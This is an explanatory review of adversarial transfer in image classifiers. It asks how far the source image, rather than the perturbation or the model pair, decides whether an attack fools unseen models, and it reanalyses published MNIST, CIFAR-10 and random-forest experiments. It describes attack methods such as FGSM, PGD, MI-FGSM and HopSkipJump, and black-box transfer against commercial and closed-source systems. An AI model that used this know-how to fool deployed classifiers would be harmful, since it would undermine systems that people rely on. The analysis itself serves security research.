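# Does the source input decide whether an adversarial example transfers between models?

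## Adversarial transfer and what a source effect would mean

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which took a photograph of a panda and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. An altered picture like this often also fools a second model that was not used to make it, which researchers call adversarial transfer. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker target a system whose inner workings are secret.

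Some adversarial examples fool nearly every model, and others fool only the one they were made on. The reason might lie in the source image, the perturbation, or the two models, and researchers have confidently taken different sides. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "the direction of perturbation, rather than the specific point in space, matters most". Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took nearly the opposite view in the title of their paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. Most of the direct measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and cover the image classifiers of those years.

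### Models, budgets and targets

A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The source input, or source image, is the unaltered image x. Adding a perturbation δ to x gives the adversarial example x′ = x + δ.

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute how the output responds to a change in any pixel. In a black-box setting, the attacker has neither, so they usually obtain or train a surrogate model for the same task, compute the perturbation on it, and send the finished example to the target model. Some papers call the surrogate the "source model", which is easy to confuse with the source image. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained simple surrogates with only 800 queries to each of two commercial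 classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common ways to measure how slight a perturbation is. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two can rank perturbations differently. On a 28-by-28 greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. An attacker normally works within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

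Transfer is untargeted if the target model gives any wrong label, and targeted if it gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. "Targeted" also describes an attack in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. Two models can give the same wrong label even when the attacker didn't choose it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier gave the same wrong digit on 84.6% of the examples that fooled both.

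### Five attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss J (the error that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)), where y is the correct label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points near the source image, so separate runs on one image end in different perturbations.

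The L2 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, with no fixed budget. The penalty stops falling once the chosen wrong class leads every other class by a set amount κ, so a larger κ gives an example that the surrogate misclassifies with more confidence.

Momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) also takes repeated steps, but each step follows a running total of past gradients in which older ones count less. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) designed it for transfer in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, arguing that plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. They tested transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, both classifiers for the thousand-class ImageNet dataset. FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time, plain iterative FGSM 22.8% and MI-FGSM 48.8%.

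HopSkipJump moves along the model's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes. It can return many different perturbations of one source image, all close to that boundary. Its inventors designed it for black-box use. For *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) wrote a faster white-box variant and ran it on their surrogate.

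FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are old methods by the standards of the field, but they remain the baselines. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reviews all three as typical attacks.

### Why the first results were averages

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered both adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they made adversarial versions of handwritten digits from MNIST for one network and measured how often other networks misclassified them, reporting an error rate for each ordered pair of models. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with 100-unit layers 20.3% of the time, while examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the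 time. Between two networks that shared no training images, the rate was 5.9%, but it rose to 43% when they enlarged the perturbations by more than half. Random noise of the enlarged size caused errors on only 2.7% of the images, so the size of the perturbations alone did not explain the transfer.

The grid suited the question of whether transfer happens at all and between which models. Papernot and colleagues formalized this practice by defining transferability from one model to another as the number of inputs, in a set representative of the task, whose perturbed version changes the second model's label. They wanted to compare families of models, so the images were only a sample to average over. Across surrogates of different kinds, a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, and a neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. According to *A Survey on Transferability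 of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the most popular metric is still the fooling rate, the share of examples that fool the target model among those that fooled the surrogate.

An average of this kind weights every image equally and hides the differences between them. A transfer rate of 45% could mean that 45% of the images always transfer and the rest never do, or that every image transfers 45% of the time. Ozbulak and colleagues complained that most studies drew their source images at random from the correctly classified ones, as though these were interchangeable. Katzir and Elovici objected that an attacker trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system has only one attempt, so an 80% average success rate offers little reassurance if failure means arrest.

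### Three meanings of "driven by the source"

Transfer can be defined for each trial before it is averaged. Let T(x, δ, S, t) equal 1 if adding the perturbation δ to the source input x changes the labels given by both the surrogate S and the target model t, and 0 otherwise. For targeted transfer, the two new labels must also agree. Katzir and Elovici use an indicator of this form. The ordinary transfer rate holds S and t fixed and averages T over many images, normally with one perturbation each. Because the image and perturbation then change together from trial to trial, no amount of such data can separate their effects.

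With the four arguments written out, the claim that the source input drives transfer turns out to have at least three meanings.

Read descriptively, the claim that the source input decides transfer means that most of the variation in T, or in some average of T, is between images and little is between perturbations of the same image. It describes a particular collection of images, perturbations and models.

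The causal claim is that replacing the perturbation, while keeping the image and both models fixed, would hardly change whether the example transfers. The replacement has to fit the perturbation budget and fool the surrogate, because a perturbation of size zero never transfers, whatever the image. Anyone who makes the causal claim therefore has to specify which alternative perturbations they mean.

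The predictive claim is that the clean image alone is enough to tell which adversarial examples will transfer. This can be false even when the descriptive claim is true, since images may differ consistently for reasons that nobody can identify from the clean images in advance. Katzir and Elovici report that perturbations of one image behave far more alike than perturbations of different images, but also that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool a given unseen model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites them for the second finding. The two findings are compatible, because an image's average transfer rate is not enough to predict what one perturbation will do to one target model.

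### The source share

The descriptive claim can be given a number. Fix the surrogate, and let q(x, δ) be the probability that the example fools a target model drawn at random from the plausible ones. In practice q is the fraction of a panel of target models that the example fools. The law of total variance splits the spread of q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | x]) + E[Var(q | x)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the image averages. The second is the variance among perturbations of one image, averaged over images. The source share is the first term as a fraction of the whole:

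source share = Var(E[q | x]) / Var(q)

Suppose there are three images, four perturbations of each, and ten target models. The table gives the fraction of the models that each perturbed image fools, in two invented cases.

| Image | Case 1: four perturbations | Mean | Case 2: four perturbations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.45 |
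| C | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.325 |

Both cases contain the same twelve numbers, so both have a transfer rate of 45% and a total variance of 0.1092. In case 1, the variance of the image means is 0.1067 and the variance within each image is 0.0025, which gives a source share of 0.98. In case 2, the variance of the image means is 0.0104 and the average variance within an image is 0.0988, which gives a source share of 0.10.

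Even that share of 0.10 is not evidence of a source effect. Randomly assigning the twelve numbers to three rows of four gives an average share of 2/11, or about 0.18, because the means of short rows differ by chance. With a hundred perturbations per image, the average share expected by chance would fall to about 0.01.

The share also depends on q being an average over target models. If case 1 instead uses the raw yes-or-no outcomes, one for each example and target model, the total variance rises to 0.2475 and the share falls to 0.43. The images differ as much as before, but the denominator now includes disagreement among the target models.

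The source share also limits how accurately q can be predicted from the clean image alone. The predictor with the smallest mean squared error is the image's own average, E[q | x], which explains a fraction of the variance equal to the source share. Accurate prediction therefore requires a high source share and a way to estimate this average without running the attacks.

### Why a high share does not settle the causal question

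The source share depends on which perturbations the experimenter tried. In case 1, suppose the last two perturbations of each image were replaced with two from a different attack, which score 0.3 and 0.2 on image A, 0.9 and 0.8 on B, and 0.6 and 0.5 on C. The source share would drop from 0.98 to about 0.25, with the same images and the same models. The original four perturbations of each image were nearly identical in what affects transfer, so their similar scores revealed little about how other perturbations would score.

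In the momentum experiments of Dong and colleagues, changing only the attack algorithm raised the success rate between one pair of models from 22.8% to 48.8%. A study that used a single algorithm would have missed that difference. Checking that the perturbations point in different directions does not help much. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the resulting perturbations were nearly orthogonal but reached very similar loss on the attacked model. They did not measure transfer across those restarts, so whether such perturbations would also transfer alike remains an open question. But the perturbations all come from one procedure with one objective, which is a narrow sample of what an attacker could do.

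The choice of images can also make the source share misleadingly low. If every image in the test set behaved like image B in case 1, the share would be zero, even though swapping one perturbation for another would still change the result by no more than 0.1. The share is a ratio, so a uniform set of images lowers it without making the perturbation matter more.

A source effect is also hard to isolate because the attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so in the usual experiment each image has its own perturbations. Any effect of what those perturbations have in common is then attributed to the image, even if the perturbation causes the transfer. One way to separate the two is to apply the same perturbation to different images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), covers universal attacks, in which a single perturbation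 fools a model on most inputs. That such attacks can work is some evidence against a source effect. Another way is to keep the image fixed and apply different kinds of perturbation, for example some that exploit non-robust features (patterns that predict the class across the data but that a small perturbation can reverse) and some that do not.

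## How margins and gradients at an image decide transfer

A short calculation shows what the image, the perturbation and the two models each contribute to transfer when an attack takes a single small step.

The target model's margin at an image x, written m_t(x), is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the target labels the image correctly and negative otherwise. We assume that both models label the unaltered image correctly, as *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transfer, requires in its definition of a transferable example.

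The gradient ∇m_t(x) lists how fast the margin changes as each pixel changes. For a small perturbation δ, the new margin is therefore roughly

m_t(x + δ) ≈ m_t(x) + δ · ∇m_t(x)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The attacker cannot see the target's gradient and uses the surrogate's instead. Among all steps of L2 length ε, the one that lowers the surrogate's margin m_S fastest is

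δ = −ε ∇m_S(x) / ‖∇m_S(x)‖

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, putting this step into the first formula gives

m_t(x + δ) ≈ m_t(x) − ε ‖∇m_t(x)‖ cos θ

The target's answer becomes wrong once its margin falls below zero, so the example fools the target when

m_t(x) < ε ‖∇m_t(x)‖ cos θ

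The surrogate has to satisfy the same condition with its own margin and gradient, and there the cosine is 1.

Under an L∞ budget the best step is that of FGSM, applied here to the margin: δ = −ε sign(∇m_S(x)). The condition becomes

m_t(x) < ε sign(∇m_S(x)) · ∇m_t(x)

Each pixel adds to the right-hand side if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if their signs differ, in proportion to the size of the target's gradient at that pixel. The right-hand side is largest when the signs agree at every pixel, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient.

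With more than two classes, a class other than the runner-up may overtake the correct one first, so an image is safe only if the condition fails for every wrong class. For the two models to agree on a wrong label, that class must also score highest in both.

With ε = 2, a target gradient of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.2, the right-hand side of the L2 condition is 2 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An adversarial example made from an image with a margin of 0.4 therefore transfers, but if the cosine drops to 0.1, the right-hand side drops to 0.3 and the example no longer transfers. If the margin is 3.5, the example can't transfer at any angle, because even a cosine of 1 gives only 3. If the margin is 2, a direct attack on the target would succeed, but a transferred example would need a cosine above 0.67.

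### Why the factors do not separate

The margin, the angle between the gradients, and the direction of the step all depend on both the image and the models. Different targets have different margins at the same image. The gradients are taken at x, so two networks can be well aligned at one image and nearly perpendicular at another. The direction of the step comes from the surrogate's gradient at x. As a rough guide, though, the margin can be assigned to the image, the length and direction of the step to the perturbation, and the angle between the gradients to the pair of models.

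Linear classifiers are the only simple case. With two classes, a linear classifier's gradient has the same length and lies along the same line at every image, so the cosine between two such models' gradients is constant. Only the margin differs from image to image, so a one-step attack that fools the surrogate transfers exactly when the image's margin is below a fixed threshold.

But a one-step attack produces only one perturbation per image. To compare several perturbations of one image, we can replace cos θ with the cosine between δ and the direction that lowers the target's margin fastest. The margin and gradient length are the same for all of them, so perturbations of equal length differ only in that cosine. If various attacks in the example above reach cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, perturbations of images with margins below 0.3 always transfer, those of images with margins above 0.9 never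 do, and for images in between it depends on the perturbation. The source share is high if most images lie outside that band and low if most lie inside it. The calculation allows either case, so how much the image matters has to be measured.

### Gradient size and alignment across pairs of models

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same relation for the loss instead of the margin. In their two-class experiments, the loss was the score for the correct class with its sign reversed, so the two relations are equivalent. A direct attack raises the target's loss by ε times the length of the target's gradient, and a transferred attack raises it by that amount times the cosine.

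They tested this on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, using weakly and strongly regularized versions of five kinds of classifier as the ten surrogates. (Regularization penalizes complexity during training and gives smoother models.) Surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. For each pair of models, they averaged the cosine over the unaltered test images. At ε = 1, this average had a correlation of 0.91 with the target's error rate under transfer divided by its error rate under direct attack. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity of the perturbations computed on the two models. On a second task, detecting Android malware, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.91. The derivation covers only one-step attacks, but gradients at the starting image were also informative for their attack, which took many steps.

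Gradient size mattered too. Within each kind of classifier, the strongly regularized version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. A direct attack at ε = 1 raised the error of a weakly regularized linear support vector machine, a classifier with a single flat boundary, to 96%, compared with 19% for the strongly regularized one. Across different kinds of classifier, larger gradients did not always mean greater vulnerability. The weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. This may be because, under the first-order condition, vulnerability depends on the ratio of margin to gradient size. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten multiplies both by ten, so the ratio and the labels stay the same.

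Strong regularization of the surrogate helped the attacker. At ε = 2, examples made on the strongly regularized support vector machine produced an average error of 69% across twelve targets, compared with 22% for examples made on the weakly regularized one. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother models changing less when the training data change. Pairs of strongly regularized machines trained on different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.14 for weakly regularized pairs.

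This is good evidence that gradients govern which pairs of models share adversarial examples, at least for small models. It is much weaker evidence about which images produce examples that transfer, because Demontis and colleagues average their measures over images, though they note that every measure depends on the starting image. *RobustBlack* (2024) also averages gradient cosines, on a larger scale, over 1,000 ImageNet images. Targets trained to resist attack were better aligned with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. Neither result shows how much the cosine varies between images for a single pair of models.

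### How many directions work, and how far apart the boundaries lie

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of an individual image succeed. They proved that at most 1/c² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least c with a given gradient, rounded down and capped at the number of pixels. For a direct attack to succeed, this cosine must be at least the image's margin divided by the product of ε and the gradient length. The paper prints the equivalent ratio upside down when applying the result, but its proof supports the form given here. With the numbers from the earlier example, an image with a margin of 0.4 has 56 such directions, an image with a margin of 2 has two, and an image with a margin of 3.5 has none. Many unrelated perturbations can therefore succeed on an image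 close to the boundary, and a strong source effect could arise this way.

The measurements used MNIST and perturbations of L2 length 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale. Between two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of a roughly 25-dimensional space of transferable examples. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%.

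The number of working directions varied widely around that average of 44, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 on the surrogate. Transfer also depended on the perturbation. Between two convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, an average of 15.18 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, but only 2.24 transferred, about one in seven, even though they all started from the same images. The choice of attack had an even larger effect. On the fully connected pair, a one-step gradient attack transferred 95% of the time, while a method that searched only the region around each image where the surrogate is exactly linear transferred 17% of the time.

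Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. From each test image, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, or a random input that the model labelled differently, and recorded where each model's label changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them. This held in all three directions, so the similarity is not limited to adversarial directions.

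For a pair of neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was a further 0.32 away. This gap grew to 0.63 when the target had been trained on adversarial examples. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries, which helps explain the high transfer rates. A perturbation of length 1.8 would often cross the surrogate's boundary but not the target's, so small differences between images and directions would decide whether it transferred. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in adversarial directions when it was the surrogate.

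Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even when both models are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic classifier that told 3s from 7s. At first, adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels of every image so that the product of the two values revealed the digit. Only the quadratic model could use this product. In terms of the first-order condition, the margins were still small enough for a direct attack on either model, but the perturbation directions that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

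### The claim that boundaries alone decide transfer

In the theoretical part of their paper, Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer depends solely on where the two models' decision boundaries lie. They were answering two objections to an older explanation, that adversarial examples transfer because models have similar boundaries. The first is that targeted and untargeted transfer rates differ, although models with similar boundaries should make the same mistakes. The second is that swapping the surrogate and the target changes the transfer rate, although similarity is the same in both directions.

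They reply by considering one example at a time. If x′ is an adversarial example for the surrogate, then x and x′ lie on opposite sides of one of the surrogate's boundaries. The example transfers if and only if x and x′ also lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries. Transfer therefore depends only on where the target's boundaries lie relative to these two points, and the models needn't be similar anywhere else. On this account, architecture, training data and random initial parameters affect transfer only through the boundaries they produce.

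The argument is valid and refutes the second objection, as an example using the first-order condition shows. Suppose two models have gradients of length 1.5 at an image, with a cosine of 0.2 between them, and the first has a margin of 0.4 and the second a margin of 1.2. With ε = 2, a direct attack reduces the margin by 2 × 1.5 = 3, enough to fool either model. A transferred attack reduces it by only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so an example made on the second model also fools the first, but an example made on the first does not fool the second. The gradient lengths and the angle are the same in both directions, so the asymmetry comes from the target's margin.

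As an explanation, however, the claim nearly restates the definition. The predicted label changes at a decision boundary, so "on opposite sides of a boundary" can only mean "given different labels". A line from x to x′ might cross two boundaries and end in a region with the original label, but that would not count as transfer. The claim would hold for any two classifiers, including ones that assigned labels at random, so no experiment could contradict it.

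For the same reason, it cannot establish how much the input contributes. It is consistent with both invented cases in the previous section, where the source shares were 0.98 and 0.10. "Where the boundary lies relative to x and x′" depends on the image, the perturbation and the target together, and "solely" does not specify how much each contributes. Katzir and Elovici draw the useful inference that different test images can give very different transfer rates for the same two models. They also conclude that predicting transfer amounts to predicting the position of an unseen model's boundary, which they then tested experimentally.

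### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The first-order condition can be wrong, unlike the boundary argument, because it treats the target's margin as changing at a constant rate along the step. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the estimated margin is off by at most Lε²/2, which is 0.4 when ε = 2 and L = 0.2. In the earlier example, the image with a margin of 3.5 is still safe, because even the best perturbation could lower its margin by at most 3.4. The image with a margin of 0.4 was estimated to end at −0.2, but its true margin could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.2. The condition is most reliable for images far from the threshold.

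Theory published in 2026 still depends on this kind of assumption. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which covers multimodal language models, proves that its method beats a simpler one after a single gradient step if there is a limit on how fast the target's gradient changes. The evidence for the complete attack is experimental. Many image classifiers violate that limit because they consist of linear pieces, and their gradients jump where the pieces meet. Curvature may matter little in small networks, though. When Tramèr and colleagues added second-order terms to the attack on a smooth MNIST network, the best perturbation still pointed almost exactly along the gradient.

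Iterative attacks raise a different problem. If the attack takes steps of length α through the points x₀ = x, x₁, x₂ and so on, and never has to return to the budget, the condition becomes

m_t(x) < α Σ ‖∇m_t(x_k)‖ cos θ_k

Only the first term of the sum uses gradients at the source image. Attacks on two images with the same margin and initial gradients can therefore diverge after a few steps.

More steps can also make transfer worse. Dong and colleagues found that plain iteration transferred less often than a single step. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) offers the explanation that the surrogate's gradient mixes a part that other models share with a part specific to the surrogate, and the specific part builds up over the iterations when each step keeps only the gradient's sign. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan,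 Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) expect more steps to improve transfer when two models' gradients are perpendicular, and recommend PGD for that case. Their CIFAR-10 experiments did not record the angles between gradients, so they do not test the idea.

Attacks sometimes transfer better than the first-order account allows. On that account, no perturbation should beat one that follows the target's own gradient. But Demontis and colleagues found surrogates that did better than a direct attack when the attacker altered the training data, and they cite earlier reports of the same result with adversarial examples. They suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution. They also transferred attacks to random forests, which combine many decision trees. A forest's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at fixed thresholds, so its gradient is zero and the first-order account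 rules out transfer. The forests still mislabelled 43% to 54% of the digits at ε = 1, about as many as random guessing between two classes would. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) analyzes transfer from the finished adversarial example instead of the clean image x. It bounds the example's expected loss on unseen targets by its loss on the surrogates plus a measure of how much the surrogates and targets disagree around the example. The bound needs no linear approximation around x and does not include the clean image's margin or gradients. However, it applies only after the attacker has made the example, and the attacker still has to know something about how the hidden targets differ from the surrogates.

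## Many perturbations of one image: evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10

Measuring how much the source image affects transfer requires many perturbations of the same image and many target models. Katzir and Elovici ran four experiments of this kind, two on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### A hundred perturbations of each digit

For MNIST, Katzir and Elovici trained one convolutional network as the surrogate and 100 more as targets. All 101 had the same architecture, training algorithm and training images, and differed only in their random initial parameters. They expected these initial parameters to matter because training hardly adjusts the network where training images are sparse, so the decision boundary there stays roughly where the initial parameters put it.

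They picked 1,000 random test images and made 100 adversarial examples from each with their white-box variant of HopSkipJump. This attack starts from the source image and a second image from the chosen wrong class. It finds the point on the line between them where the surrogate's label changes, takes a small step perpendicular to the boundary there, and draws a new line from the source image to the resulting point. Repeating this brings the boundary point closer to the source image. A different second image can lead to a different perturbation.

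For each of the 100,000 examples, Katzir and Elovici recorded the fraction of the 100 targets that it fooled, which is q in the source-share formula. The mean q was 0.08 for untargeted transfer and 0.02 for targeted transfer. Very few images had an average untargeted q of 0.8 or higher, and none had an average targeted q above 0.6. The standard deviation of untargeted q among the perturbations of one image was 0.02 on average, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. They concluded that transfer is "highly dependent on the source point".

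The average of 0.02 mostly reflects images whose perturbations hardly transfer at all. If an image's perturbations fool 1% of the targets on average, the standard deviation of that share can't exceed 0.1, so many such images pull the average down. Katzir and Elovici did notice that the perturbations of some images varied a lot.

### The same design on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 101 copies of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network, again with different starting values. It used 100 source images with 100 perturbations each. Mean transfer was 0.36 untargeted and 0.23 targeted. The standard deviation averaged 0.19 within an image and was 0.45 overall. The paper doesn't specify which kind of transfer these standard deviations describe, but it must be untargeted, because numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.23 can't have a standard deviation above 0.42.

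Katzir and Elovici also asked whether different perturbations of one image fool the same networks. They plotted the spread of targeted q for each image and found several images with a high median and a wide spread. From this they inferred that individual perturbations fool different sets of networks. Perturbations that fool different numbers of networks must fool different sets, but the smaller set may lie entirely inside the larger one. Two perturbations could also each fool 50 networks with none in common, and the plot would show no difference.

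### From standard deviations to source shares

Katzir and Elovici did not calculate source shares, but their standard deviations put limits on them. The formula needs the average variance within an image, whereas they report the average standard deviation. Squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares, unless all the values are equal. Squaring 0.02 therefore understates the variance within images, and the resulting share is an upper bound:

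MNIST: source share ≤ 1 − 0.02² / 0.18² ≈ 0.99

CIFAR-10: source share ≤ 1 − 0.19² / 0.45² ≈ 0.82

The true shares could be well below these bounds. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 digits had no variation and the other 100 had a standard deviation of 0.2. The average standard deviation would still be 0.02, but the average variance would be 0.004 instead of 0.0004, and the source share would be 0.88.

The source share also has a lower bound. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the average variance within an image is at most half the average standard deviation. The source share is therefore at least 0.69 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, which means that most of the variance in these experiments lies between images.

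The table gives these ranges, calculated from the rounded figures in the paper. The table's last column covers another MNIST experiment, in which the targets were random forests.

| | MNIST, networks | CIFAR-10, networks | MNIST, random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean untargeted transfer | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Average standard deviation within an image | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Overall standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
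| Source share (calculated) | 69–99% | 53–82% | 53–88% |
| Image's share of the variance in single yes-or-no outcomes (calculated) | at most 43% | at most 72% | at most 62% |

The bottom row matters to an attacker who faces one particular network rather than the average of a hundred. On MNIST, the image accounts for less than half of the variance in outcomes against a single network, which is consistent with Katzir and Elovici's claim that nobody can predict such outcomes.

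The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's remark in the paper that perfect transfer on CIFAR-10 is extremely rare. With a mean of 0.36, the standard deviation can be at most 0.48, and it reaches that only if 36% of the examples fool every target and the rest fool none. The reported standard deviation is 0.45, close to the maximum. The remark may be literally true. If 39% of the examples each fooled 92 of the 100 networks and the rest fooled none, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported ones without a single case of perfect transfer. But near-perfect transfer can't have been rare, because these figures require at least about a fifth of the examples to have fooled more than 80 networks.

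The same figures imply that the CIFAR-10 networks mostly agreed about each example. Disagreement among them accounts for about 12% of the variance in individual outcomes, compared with 56% on MNIST. This agreement fits poorly with the paper's description of the boundary's position as "somewhat chaotic".

### Changing only the surrogate

Those two experiments used only one surrogate per dataset. To test whether the choice of surrogate mattered, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, using two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They drew another 100 images at random and made 100 adversarial examples per image on each surrogate, pairing examples made with identical attack settings. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome 82% of the time for targeted transfer and 80% for untargeted transfer.

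In most of these agreements, the attack failed with both surrogates. Katzir and Elovici therefore excluded the examples that fooled no target with either surrogate, and agreement fell to 14% for targeted and 27% for untargeted transfer. They took this as evidence that transfer depends heavily on the surrogate's random starting values.

The exclusion could only have lowered agreement, because the surrogates agreed in every excluded case. They had agreed on 80 of every 100 untargeted outcomes. For agreement to fall to 27%, the exclusion must have removed about 73 of those 80, leaving 7 agreements and 20 disagreements. The rarer transfer is, the more joint failures there are to remove, so the 27% is hard to interpret without comparing it with chance.

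If the 7 remaining agreements were all joint successes, the two surrogates' success rates add up to about 34%. If the surrogates succeeded independently at those rates, both would succeed in at most 3% of cases. Joint success in 7% of cases would be more than twice that, as one would expect if the image matters whichever surrogate the attacker uses. However, if the exclusion removed whole examples rather than single outcomes, some of the 7 could be joint failures, and the excess over chance might disappear.

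These figures also imply that mean transfer from the two surrogates was at most about 17%, less than half the 36% in the previous CIFAR-10 experiment. The paper does not explain the difference. A new draw of 100 images would typically shift the mean by about four percentage points, too little to account for the difference. The surrogates may have been worse than the earlier one, which would support Katzir and Elovici's argument that the surrogate matters.

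Low agreement on single outcomes is also compatible with a strong image effect. Suppose every perturbation of an image fools half of the targets, whichever of the two surrogates produced it. If the sets of targets fooled from each surrogate are unrelated, the outcomes will agree only half the time, even though the image's average is the same for both surrogates. A correlation between the two surrogates' image averages would show whether the image has a strong effect, but Katzir and Elovici show their results only as heat maps.

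Other work confirms that different examples can fool networks of the same design. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used PGD to attack one ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and tested the examples on another with the same architecture and training data. The attack fooled the first network 98% of the time and the second about 20%. It could change each pixel by only one step on the 255-step brightness scale, so many examples may have barely crossed the first network's decision boundary.

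### Random forests as targets

In the last of the four experiments, Katzir and Elovici kept the MNIST surrogate and its adversarial examples but replaced the target networks with 100 random forests. Mean transfer rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Across the examples, the correlation between the fraction of networks fooled and the fraction of forests fooled was only 0.24. They concluded that the two fractions are "practically independent", so an attacker can't use tests on one kind of model to predict transfer to another.

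The reported means rule out a high correlation, so 0.24 is less surprising than it looks. Even if every example that fooled any network also fooled every forest, the covariance would be at most 0.08 × (1 − 0.74), or about 0.021. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 0.18 and 0.37, gives a maximum correlation of 0.31. The observed 0.24 is about three quarters of that.

When an example fools a network, it also fools about 94% of the forests on average, compared with 74% for examples in general. When an example fools a forest, it fools only about 10% of the networks on average. An image's tendency to transfer therefore depends on the family of targets, since many images whose examples rarely fool networks produce examples that fool most forests. But images that transfer to networks usually transfer to forests too.

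The high rate for forests probably has more to do with how decision trees work than with the images. Demontis and colleagues explain that trees take their thresholds from values that occur in the training data. If a pixel is black in most images of one class, the threshold is very close to black, and a tiny change can cross it. An attack with an L2 budget changes almost every pixel a little, so nearly every path through a tree probably contains at least one changed pixel. Their forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attack altered only a few features of each app.

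Random noise might therefore fool the forests about as often as these adversarial examples do. Katzir and Elovici don't report a test with noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 is transfer in the usual sense and how much is sensitivity to any change.

### An attack that stops at the boundary

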